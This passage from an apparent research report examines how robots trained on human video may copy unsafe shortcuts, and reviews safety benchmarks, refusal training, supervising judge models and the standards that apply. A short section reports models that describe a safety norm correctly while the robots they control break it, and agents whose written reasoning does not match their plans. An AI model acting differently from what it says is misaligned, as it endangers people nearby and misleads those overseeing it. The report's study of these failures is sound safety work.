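The robot stored each answer as a range from 0 (not allowed) to 1 (allowed), so that conflicting answers could widen the range. For talking quietly in a library, the range was 0 to 0.5. A range shows disagreement better than a single number does, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do next, and Ayub and Wagner left that to later work. The robot also has to know where it is, and it recognized only 80% of the places in familiar categories.

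Widening the range makes sense when people disagree about what to do in the same setting, but not when the right behavior depends on the setting. Suppose 60 of 100 households keep bleach in a locked cupboard because they have small children, and the other 40 keep it on a shelf. A policy that can't tell the households apart would learn to lock the bleach away 60% of the time. In homes with small children, it would leave the bleach within reach 40% of the time, although none of those families do.

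Using the stricter rule everywhere would protect the children. But it could leave an older person with weak hands unable to reach her own cleaning supplies, so a robot would still need to ask.

### Stating the rule in words

A developer could tell the robot the rule. In NormGym, this more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success. A written rule can cover accidents too rare to appear in the footage, and a factory can change it without retraining the robot. Olson and Forbus wanted ordinary people to teach norms this way, with sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus." Some developers collect such instructions in documents called robot constitutions.

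Written rules have gaps too, because someone has to think of each precaution and phrase it in terms of things the robot can sense. A robot that can't tell whether a machine is running can't follow "never reach into a running machine," but it could follow "press the stop button and check that the light is off."

Rules need exceptions as well. A mechanic may have to watch a machine run slowly with its cover open to find a fault.

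A robot may also break a rule it has been told. Even in NormGym's simple grid, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one test in eleven after being told the rule. A physical robot also has to turn the words into movements, and in SafeStage a general safety reminder barely changed what the robots did.

It might seem sensible to combine written rules with evidence from footage, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose a robot reads the factory's rulebook and is 95% sure that the rule about the switch is in force. It then sees 300 skips and no reprimands. With the same invented rates as before, the odds that the rule exists fall to

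(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.98 / 0.999)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06

or a probability of about 6%. The robot would conclude that the rule is no longer in force, when all it has seen is that nobody enforces it. Developers should therefore treat a written safety rule as fixed, and use the footage to learn where the switch is and how to reach it.

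## How would a test reveal a copied shortcut?

Most robot tests mainly report a success rate, which can hide a shortcut. Two robots that each clear 95 of 100 jams have the same success rate, even if one always switches the packaging machine off first and the other skips that step in 30 of them.

A test can reveal the shortcut only if it records how the robot did the task and covers the situations where people skip the precaution, such as busy shifts at the packaging machine.

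The test also needs many trials. To be 95% confident that a robot skips the switch in fewer than 1% of jams, testers need 299 trials without a skip. At 20 jams a day, a robot with a 1% skip rate would still reach into a running machine about once every five days.

### Scoring how the robot did the task

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (mostly tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks). It keeps their tasks and definitions of success, records forces, positions and angles during each attempt, and checks them against eight kinds of limit. For example, contact force must not exceed 200 newtons (roughly the weight of 20 kg), objects that aren't part of the task must not move more than 5 mm, and a held object must not tilt more than 15 degrees while the robot carries it. A limit applies only where it makes sense.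 Putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it, so the tilt limit doesn't apply to that task.

The limits are in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measurements that change over time. It yields a robustness score, the margin by which an attempt stayed within a limit or broke it. For contact force, the score is

ρ = minₜ (200 − Fₜ)

where Fₜ is the force in newtons at moment t. The worst moment determines the score. An attempt with a peak force of 150 newtons scores 50 and is safe, one with a peak of 201 scores −1, and one with a peak of 500 scores −300.

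A pass-or-fail check would treat the last two attempts alike. Because newtons can't be compared directly with degrees or millimeters, Fan and colleagues convert each violation into a severity between 0 and 1:

severity = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / Δ)

Each limit has a fixed scale, Δ, which is 200 newtons for contact force. A peak of 201 newtons therefore has a severity of 0.005, a peak of 300 has 0.5, and any peak of 400 or more has 1. An attempt's severity is that of its worst violation.

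They tested 24 policies. On LIBERO, 15 policies had average success rates above 90%, yet each of them broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of its attempts. On the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful attempts broke a limit. Four of the nine kitchen policies show why the choice of measure matters:

| Policy | Success rate | Succeeded but broke a limit | Share of successes that broke a limit | Average severity |
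|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 12.3% | 38% | 0.318 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 19.8% | 47% | 0.195 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 26.3% | 56% | 0.268 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 37.7% | 46% | 0.233 |

π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of all nine policies, but largely because it seldom succeeded, and its average severity was the worst. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate but came sixth for the share of attempts that stayed within every limit.

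Some violations are weak evidence about the policy. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a limit in every successful attempt. The task may be impossible within the limits, or the limits may be too strict for it. Testers should therefore compare several policies before blaming a violation on one policy's training data.

Checks like these can also help correct a policy. Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 1,600 times on one set of LIBERO tasks and formed 607 pairs of successful attempts, each matching a safer attempt with a less safe one from the same starting position. They then trained the policy to prefer the safer one. The share of attempts that stayed within every limit rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The policy could not have learned this preference from success labels,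 because both attempts in every pair had succeeded.

The simulated scenes contain no people, and the checks don't cover heat or actual spills. Simulated contact forces can be inaccurate, and the force limit is the same for a steel plate as for a ceramic one. A small pilot on a real arm covered two kinds of limit, and 4 of its 26 successful attempts were unsafe. Fan and colleagues also didn't vary how the demonstrators behaved, so the violations could come from copied habits or from clumsiness.

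None of the eight limits covers the packaging machine, but the same logic could express the rule that the power must be off whenever the robot's hand is inside. A simulator can record at every moment whether the power is on, so testers could check the rule automatically.

### Pairing safe and harmful versions of a task

Handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife take nearly the same movement, so a force limit that allows one will also allow the other. Researchers use the term "semantic safety" for safety that depends on what the objects and people are. It is hard to test because a robot that fails to hand over the knife may have dropped it by accident.

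*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each harmful scene with safe ones that require the same motions. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stovetop in the harmful one. If the robot can do the safe version but doesn't do the harmful one, lack of skill is probably not the reason.

They also record how far the robot gets, in three stages. The robot attempts the task when its gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. It commits when the gripper or the object it is moving reaches a position where the outcome is imminent. It succeeds when it completes the task, which in a harmful scene means causing the harm. A later stage counts only if the robot has reached the one before it.

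The middle stage, commit, helps identify robots that avoid harm only because they are clumsy. In a simulated task that involved putting something into a power outlet, a policy called NORA completed the harm in 34% of trials and another, VLA-Adapter, in 36%. But NORA reached the commit stage in 62% of trials and VLA-Adapter in only 46%, so NORA's slightly lower rate of harm came from failing more often at the last step.

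Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models only on safe demonstrations. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the harmful tasks.

The same thing happened on a real robot arm running π0. The researchers ran 100 trials per instruction, with safe substitutes for the hazards, such as a soft mannequin for the baby. They compared ordinary training with training that included demonstrations of refusal:

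| Task | Safe version completed | Harmful version completed | Safe version, with refusal training | Harmful version, with refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
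| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

After ordinary training, the robot completed the harmful versions 86% as often as the safe ones. The figure would be near 100% for a robot that ignored the difference in meaning, though dropped objects in the longer tasks may account for part of the gap.

Refusal training adds an equal number of generated examples in which the robot receives a harmful instruction, approaches the scene and returns to its starting position before committing to the harmful action. In simulation, this cut π0's rate of completed harm from 33% to 4% and its commit rate from 61% to 6%, without reducing success on the safe tasks. The remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that look or sound alike, such as safe and unsafe things to hand to a baby.

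These results are impressive, but zero harmful completions in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The refusal examples also seem to come from the same set of scenarios as the tests, so the results don't show that the robot would refuse a kind of harm it had never practiced refusing.

The other remedy leaves the policy unchanged and adds a separate vision-language model as a judge. The judge checks the scene and the instruction at the start of the task and about every 20 steps after that, and it can make the robot hold still. On average, the version built on Qwen3-VL-32B caught 77% of the harmful tasks and stopped 10% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a wallet. In the fire category, it also stopped a third of the safe tasks.

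HazardArena has a more basic limitation as a test for copied shortcuts. The harm is part of the instruction, so a robot can avoid it by refusing. At the packaging machine, the robot is told only to clear the jam, and it should do that, but with the power off.

Testers could adapt the paired design by giving the robot the same jam and instruction twice, once with the machine's power light on and once with it off. They would disconnect the motor beforehand so that only the light differed. A robot that had copied the shortcut would sometimes reach straight in with the light on. A careful robot would go to the switch when the light was on and reach straight in when it was off. The test would also reveal a robot that presses the switch regardless of the light and so could turn a stopped machine back on.

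### Testing judgment in words and plans

Questioning a model is much cheaper than running a robot, so many benchmarks test judgment without any movement. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person clips from Ego4D, which some developers also use to train robots. The model sees a clip, then picks the most appropriate next action from five options and the best justification for it. Human reviewers decided which answers were right, so the test concerns the injunctive norm (what people should do) rather than what the person in the clip did next.

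People got both parts right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time with the video and 22.1% without it. Rezaei and colleagues attribute over 70% of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models notice social cues well but still have trouble choosing a complete response. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) tested 45 models on 8,000 questions about egocentric video, showing them only what had happened so far. The best score for noticing cues, such as where someone was looking or pointing, was 93.6%. But no model reached 14.7% when it had to decide whether to respond, in what general way and with which specific action, and get all three right.

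The models did better than that number suggests, because a single wrong choice makes the whole response wrong. A model that got each of four independent choices right 60% of the time would score only 13%. A more worrying result for robots is that the models often guessed too early. Before human experts could tell what a person intended, the models chose a specific intention 26% to 51% of the time instead of answering that the evidence was insufficient.

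The closest match to a skipped precaution is a test of plans. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, built 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can reach an ordinary goal with or without following a social norm. The instruction states the goal and leaves out the norm, much as an instruction to clear a jam leaves out the switch. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each received an image of the scene and wrote a sequence of actions. The researchers then repeated the test with hints:

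| What the model was told | Norm followed | Goal reached and norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The goal and a broad category, such as traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The goal and the specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

With no hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, often while breaking the norm. In the scenes about washing used dishes, they reached the goal 64.7% of the time and never followed the norm. Stating the rule raised compliance in those scenes to 42.7%.

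Zhao and colleagues also tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Describing the relevant facts in the scene, without mentioning any norm, raised it to 67.1%. This suggests that the model's main difficulty was identifying which parts of the scene mattered.

NormAct scores the written plan, not a robot's movements. A low score therefore shows that a planner would leave out a step, but a robot might not carry out the step even when the score is high. The test's scenes are also synthetic, and its norms vary between cultures.

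### Learning about danger from injury reports

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a large collection of questions based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. They also used such data to automatically generate robot constitutions, sets of safety rules placed at the start of a model's prompt. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3% agreement with the benchmark's answers, higher than with human-written constitutions or none. They also developed ways to revise constitutions automatically, which raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6% and tended to make the rules more general.

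Injury reports complement video of people at work. Most shortcuts on video end well and so look harmless, whereas hospitals write injury reports only when something has gone wrong. A constitution based on those reports could include precautions that hardly anyone in the footage takes. But the reports don't show how often people took the same risk without getting hurt, so they are a poor basis for estimating how likely an injury is.

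The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, moves closer to action. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe three parts:

- 319 written scenarios, in which a model identifies the likely injury and judges whether a proposed action would make it more or less likely.
- 287 generated videos of accidents, in which it also has to find the last moment when someone could have intervened.
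- 164 images with a statement of a robot's physical limits, in which it has to point to objects the robot can handle safely.

Models did best at identifying the likely injury in a written scenario, the task furthest from action, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3%. The top score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognizing risks from video than from text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. On the images, even the best model violated the robot's stated limits 38.6% of the time. This matters for imitation because a person on video may lift a load that is too heavy for the robot.

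These scores are from September 2025, and newer models do better on at least some similar tests. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new reasoning model for robots outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following physical safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, for models that direct a robot by calling other software. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. The test is closer to deployment than a quiz is, but it covers only the model that makes the plan, so it could miss a shortcut in the policy that carries the plan out.

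### When a model knows the rule and the robot breaks it

A model can describe a norm correctly while the robot it controls violates it. The clearest example is the knife test in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*.

NormAct points the same way. The models followed far more norms when they were told the rule, so they were often able to produce a suitable plan but didn't do so unprompted. (Stating the rule also helped in NormGym, but there the models couldn't have known the rules beforehand.)

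*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, describes an agent that mentioned obstacles in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans. In another study it covers, agents reliably approved valid actions when they received all the evidence, but succeeded much less often when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves. Part of that drop may come from the extra work of gathering evidence rather than a failure to apply what they knew.

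The evidence is thinner for VLAs. Chen and colleagues point out that their judge recognized many of the hazards their policies went on to create. They suspect that training on actions suppresses the safety knowledge in the underlying vision-language model or fails to connect it to movement. But the judge was a separate model, so the policies' underlying models may never have had the same knowledge.

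Developers could show the model a jammed machine with the power light on, ask what a worker should do first, and then run the policy built from that model in the same scene. If the model recommended switching off the power but the robot didn't do it, improving the written rules would probably not help much, and the developers should correct the robot's actions or block the unsafe ones. If the model didn't recommend switching off the power either, it might only need the missing information. The robot could also switch off the power even though the model answered wrongly, because it had copied careful demonstrators, so a quiz score alone doesn't prove how a robot will behave.

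### Planting a habit on purpose

The benchmarks above can detect unsafe behavior, but they don't vary how often demonstrators take a shortcut, so they can't show that a robot copied one. A direct experiment would deliberately include a shortcut in the human video and check whether the robot takes it too.

The test can use a harmless habit in place of a dangerous one. Suppose people take blocks out of a tray that has a lamp and a button beside it. The careful way is to press the button, which turns the lamp off, before reaching in. The shortcut is to reach in with the lamp on. People get the blocks out either way, just as a worker can clear a jammed machine whether or not it is running.

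Each person would film both versions. The researchers would then build training sets of 1,000 clips that differed only in how many clips showed the shortcut, and train the same kind of policy on each set. As in Kareer and colleagues' egg-sorting experiment, the robot data would not show which convention to follow. The robot would learn from it how to press the button and pick up blocks, but not whether one comes before the other.

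The earlier calculations predict different results depending on how the robot chooses its actions:

| Clips with the shortcut | Skips by a robot that samples | Skips by a robot that takes the commonest act |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 100% |

If human habits don't transfer, the skip rate should be about the same in every row. The policy trained on video with no shortcuts is the control. If it skips the button in 8% of trials, it can't have copied that from the video, so the likely cause is clumsiness.

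Skipping a step is also easier than performing it, so a weak policy could look like one that copied the shortcut. To check for this, the researchers could plant a second habit in the videos that is no easier than its alternative, such as emptying the tray from the left rather than the right.

Researchers could test the effect of context with training videos in which people skip the button more often when blocks pile up on the table. A robot that had learned this pattern would also skip more often when it saw a pile. In another training set, most of the clips with skips could happen to show a gray tablecloth. If changing only the cloth changed the robot's behavior, the policy would be relying on a spurious cue.

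Since the researchers would know which clips show the shortcut, they could simulate a filter of any quality. They could then test whether the robot's skip rate falls as much as the share of bad clips does, which was an assumption in the earlier filter calculations.

Researchers could just as easily test whether later robot training removes a copied habit. After training the robot on the human video, they could add 20, 100 or 500 careful robot demonstrations, all recorded at a tidy table. If the robot then always pressed the button at a tidy table but still skipped it when blocks piled up, the later training would have hidden the habit without removing it.

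The main test would take about 25 hours of robot time, which is manageable. Telling a 10% skip rate from a 30% one takes about 62 trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four training sets, with three training runs for each and two table conditions, would require 1,488 trials, assuming a minute per trial. Testing the filters and the later robot training would add to that, as would measuring rare skips.

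The lamp test can't show whether a model's general knowledge would counteract a copied shortcut, because that knowledge gives it no reason to turn off a lamp before reaching into a tray. Its general knowledge may well include the rule about switching off machinery, so the researchers could repeat the experiment with a disconnected packaging machine, keeping the layout and movements as similar as possible. If the robot skipped the machine's switch less often than the lamp's button after training on the same share of bad clips, the difference would be an estimate of how much its general knowledge protects people from a copied habit.

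## What do these limits mean in homes and workplaces?

Few robots trained on human video work outside laboratories yet, so there is no accident record. If a shortcut gets past filtering and testing, the harm will depend on where the robot works, how many copies of it exist, and what else could stop it.

### Where the robots are

NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, is one of the first general-purpose robots sold for housework. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). Production is under way in California, and 1X plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. 1X has said it trained NEO's world model partly on about 900 hours of first-person human video, so the robot could plausibly pick up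 habits from the people filmed.

1X lets owners schedule a remote "1X Expert" to guide NEO through a chore it doesn't know. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that operators will partly control the first robots. 1X hasn't specified which functions will work without human help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. This makes it hard to predict how much of NEO's behavior will come from human video and how much from its operators.

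In workplaces, Nexuni and Foxconn are trying out NVIDIA's GR00T 2, but working humanoids of any kind are still rare. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an article on an investor site, cites Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot. He estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year but that only a few thousand are working. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the field, has three robots at its flagship customer. These counts don't show how many of the robots learned from human video.

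Some robots rely much less on imitation. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the general-purpose model GPT Astra directed a humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen by choosing from ready-made skills, such as picking up objects and opening drawers. The robot found medicine in a drawer, handed it to someone and threw out a spoiled carton. If such a robot skipped a precaution, the likely cause would be the model's plan or a missing skill. The skills in the demonstration didn't include washing anything.

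### Factories and kitchens

Factories have learned from accidents to keep people and robots apart. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with an accident at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979. After a problem with the automated inventory system, a worker, Robert Williams, climbed into the storage racks to get parts himself, and a robot's arm struck and killed him.

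A factory can now combine fences, written procedures and trained staff. It can also fit the packaging machine with an interlock, a device that cuts the power whenever someone opens the guard. A robot then can't reach into the running machine, whatever it learned from the 300 careless clips. An interlock is probably the most reliable protection against this shortcut, because it doesn't depend on the policy or on a camera. (Workers do sometimes defeat interlocks, and a robot could learn that from video too.)

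Humanoids are starting to leave fenced areas, according to *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026). A factory that removes the fence still has its procedures and trained staff, which most homes lack. Jae-Seong Lee, a South Korean technology policy researcher, makes a similar comparison in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Designers of industrial robots can usually limit the task, the workspace and the people nearby, but a home robot has to cope with children, older people, visitors, pets and clutter. Lee considers these normal conditions rather than edge cases.

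Mistakes also produce weaker feedback in homes than in factories. Suppose a robot cuts raw chicken and then slices tomatoes with the same unwashed knife. People who get sick will notice hours or days later and may blame a restaurant. An accident at the packaging machine would be obvious at once, and the factory would probably investigate it.

In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty." Video of healthy adults running their own baths would be a poor guide because it doesn't record the water temperature, and a frail resident may not be able to get out quickly if the water is too hot.

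### One habit in every robot

If 1,000 robots replace 1,000 workers and skip the switch just as often, the total number of skips stays the same. But workers have different habits. If 300 of them always skip the switch and 700 never do, a supervisor can retrain the 300. The robots all run the same policy, so each one would skip it about 30% of the time.

Copying can also turn a majority habit into a universal one. If 60% of the cooks in the footage rinse knives without soap, robots that always take the most common action will do the same in every household that buys one, including households that used to wash their knives with soap.

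A large fleet makes rare accidents frequent enough to notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot leaves a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove once in 100 meals, and that one in 100,000 of those lapses leads to a burn. A home where the robot cooks once a day would have a burn about once in 27,000 years, so no family could discover the danger from its own experience. Across 100,000 such homes, there would be three or four burns a year. The manufacturer could discover the pattern only if customers reported the accidents and someone noticed that they shared a cause.

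The manufacturer could then correct every robot with one update, much as Tesla did to disable the rolling stops it had programmed into its cars. Retraining 100,000 people would be far harder. But an update can also spread a new fault to every home overnight.

The robot's body changes the risk too. A worker who reaches into a running machine mainly endangers her own hand. A robot can't be injured, but its arm could break off a part and throw it at someone. A colleague who sees the robot working inside the machine might also assume the power is off and reach in.

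In a collision, a robot arm with three times the moving mass of a person's arm carries three times the energy at the same speed (½mv²). NEO's soft body and slow movements should reduce this danger, but they don't make up for missing senses. For example, a robot without the right sensor wouldn't notice gas that a cook might smell.

Even careful habits may not transfer to a robot. A cook in a video might wash her hands after touching raw meat, but a robot with unsealed joints can't put its hands under a tap.

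### Robots that keep learning

1X says NEO learns while an Expert guides it through a new chore. Continued learning could help it pick up local norms, such as whether a family locks up its bleach.

A robot could also learn the household's shortcuts. A couple without children might leave knives near the edge of the counter, and the robot might keep doing so when a toddler visits. If the company pools what its robots learn, one family's habit could affect robots in other homes.

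A robot that learns from its own successes could make a shortcut more common without seeing anyone take it again. Suppose the robot at the packaging machine skips the switch in 30% of jams and retrains every week on only the attempts that cleared the jam. With the invented success rates from earlier (95% with the shortcut and 80% with the switch), the odds of skipping after n weeks are

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.95 / 0.80)ⁿ

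The robot would skip the switch half the time after five weeks and about 70% of the time after ten. This assumes it samples its actions and never gets better at using the switch. Counting an attempt as a success only if the power was off would prevent this drift.

Lee points out that a robot changes what people do, which changes what the robot sees. A family that trusts its robot to turn off the stove may stop checking, so a lapse that used to be harmless could start a fire. A test before the sale would miss this because the family stops checking only afterwards.

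### Safeguards outside the policy

Some safeguards work however the robot learned its task. The simplest are limits on force and speed, which can make a collision less harmful and prevent some careless handling, such as squeezing a cup too hard. But these limits don't stop a robot from using an unwashed knife or reaching gently into a running machine.

A robot can also stop when someone comes close. Hansen and Xu report that in Google's tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in an earlier model is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system." Stopping this way would suit a factory aisle better than a small kitchen, where someone is nearby most of the time. It also doesn't prevent delayed harm, such as people eating a contaminated salad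 after the robot has finished.

Stopping can itself be dangerous for a robot that balances on two legs, because it may fall if it loses power. Most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when still, according to a report on humanoid standards (IEEE, 2025).

#### Predicting unsafe movements

*SafeMimic* checks movements before the robot makes them. The system divides a video of a person into steps, converts the person's motion to the robot's point of view, and generates candidate actions close to what the person did. A safety Q-function then estimates the probability that each candidate leads to a failure:

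Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) E[I(s′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if the current situation is already unsafe and 0 otherwise, and E[I(s′)] is the probability that action a leads to an unsafe situation s′. The researchers trained a separate function in simulation for each type of failure, and they use the highest estimate as the action's risk. The robot takes the safest candidate action. If every candidate looks too risky, it reverses its last action and tries other options, eventually including a different grip.

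The tests used a real robot and seven household tasks. When the robot copied the person's motion directly, a human monitor marked 13.4% of its actions as unsafe, compared with 0.5% when the safety functions checked each action. When the robot explored alternatives, the rate was 14.2% without the functions and 0.6% with them. Exploration was necessary because direct copying never completed a whole task. The full system completed at least two of its five attempts at every task.

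This is strong evidence that a robot can imitate a person's goal without copying every movement. In one task, copying the person's grip on a saucepan would have made the robot's arm hit the sink, so the robot picked up the pan from above. The method is therefore well suited to actions that are safe for a person but would be unsafe for a robot making the same movements.

The remaining errors matter in long tasks. If a chore takes 100 actions and each has an independent 0.6% chance of being unsafe, 45% of chores would include at least one unsafe action. The functions also cover only six types of failure: arm collisions, base collisions, joint limits, excessive force, loss of grip and dropped objects. The saucepan task ends when the robot turns on the tap. If the robot then let the sink overflow, that would not count as any of the six failures.

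#### A model that supervises

A supervising model can check for a wider range of problems. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans a task, uses a separate policy to carry out the movements, and monitors the video for failures such as spills and slips. It could in principle flag an unwashed knife if it has learned that precaution and can detect that the robot skipped it.

Its test results suggest it would sometimes miss problems or notice them late. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment of a key event in a video, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. A hand moving at half a meter per second travels 48 cm in that time. When it had to place each frame in one of five stages of progress, it was right 57.4% of the time. Neither test was about shortcuts or measured how quickly it can stop a robot.

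The table compares these safeguards, along with the interlock, on the four kinds of bad habit:

| Safeguard | Skipped precaution | Broken rule | Careless handling | Act safe only for a skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Only the one it enforces | Only the one it enforces | No | Only at the guarded machine |
| Force and speed limits | No | Only rules about force or speed | Some rough handling | Can reduce the harm |
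| Stopping near people | Only if someone is close | Only rules about distance | No | Protects people nearby |
| SafeMimic's safety functions | Only if it leads to one of the six failures | Same | Excessive force and drops | Often, if the robot's body is the problem |
| Supervising model | If it knows the precaution and can see that it is missing | If it knows the rule and can see the violation | Visible spills and slips | If it recognizes the risk in time |

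Only the supervising model could catch a wide range of skipped precautions, and it is also the least predictable of the five.

### What the rules ask for

The main international standard for home robots is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. When ISO (2014) published it, there were no complete, internationally recognized limits for pain or injury from impacts. A revision was moving toward final approval in May 2026. According to Lee, the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no binding test methods for hazards that arise between people and robots.

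Factory robots fall under ISO 10218. The 2025 revision added requirements for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ISO excludes consumer products and places open to the public from the standard.

ISO 25785-1, still a committee draft, will cover robots that must actively balance, but only in workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access. Its scope excludes household use and specific hygiene requirements, so it won't set balance or hygiene rules for a humanoid in a home kitchen. Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*.

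ISO's published scopes for these standards don't mention where training demonstrations come from or how good they are. Research may not fill this gap soon. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer concerned standards.

The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closest to asking manufacturers about demonstrations. It takes effect on January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. If sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety-related operations, the manufacturer's technical file must describe, where appropriate, the data and the development, testing and validation processes. A manufacturer could mention human video in that description without saying whether anyone checked the video for shortcuts.

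The regulation also requires that surfaces touching food be easy to clean, but this applies to the robot's design and doesn't require the robot to wash a knife between cutting chicken and cutting tomatoes.

Stronger requirements may follow in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, but it requires the European Commission to add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. These must apply by August 2, 2028. The AI Act's data requirements cover the origin of training data and biases that could affect health and safety, and they require data to be representative and as free of errors as possible.

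These requirements may be less effective against copied habits. Representative data could still teach a robot to skip the switch, because footage in which 30% of workers skip it may accurately represent real work. The requirements also cover only high-risk systems, and a chore policy may not count as one. Under the 2026 regulation, AI meant only for convenience or automation doesn't perform a safety function. But the regulation's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people, which could cover a robot's policy.

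Robots that keep learning may face closer scrutiny in the EU. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the EU's list for stricter assessment includes safety components that change their own behavior through machine learning. The list wouldn't necessarily cover a robot that learns only how a family likes its towels folded.

US workplace safety law doesn't address training demonstrations either. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognized serious hazards. OSHA's lockout rule often requires employers to cut a machine's power before a worker reaches in to clear a jam, with an exception for some minor routine work. Because the rule protects employees, an employer might not violate it by letting a robot reach into a running machine with nobody nearby. The law also generally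 doesn't cover people families hire for ordinary housework.

### Are several layers enough?

Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it passes through every layer. The layers cover the meaning of a situation, the robot's physical movements and how people operate it. The argument is reasonable, since developers don't need a perfect policy if other systems reliably catch its mistakes.

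The argument is much stronger when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of unsafe acts. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of unsafe acts. But if half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a camera view that doesn't show whether the power is on, all three miss about 5%, or 50 times as many.

Lee objects that checking each component can't establish safety, because safety depends on the people as well as the robot. He also asks who decides what counts as normal behavior or acceptable risk. Older adults are among the main intended users of care robots, but he says the groups writing the standard don't systematically include them. The Robot Report argues that companies can't safely deploy humanoids alongside people until the new standards are finished.

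That last claim seems too strong for a slow, light robot doing a narrow task. Lee's objection is harder to answer in a home. An interlock at the packaging machine can make up for a bad habit in the policy, but no comparable device makes a robot wash a knife. Google DeepMind also tells people who test its models that they are responsible for using them safely. A family can keep a toddler out of the kitchen but can't find out which shortcuts were in the training footage.
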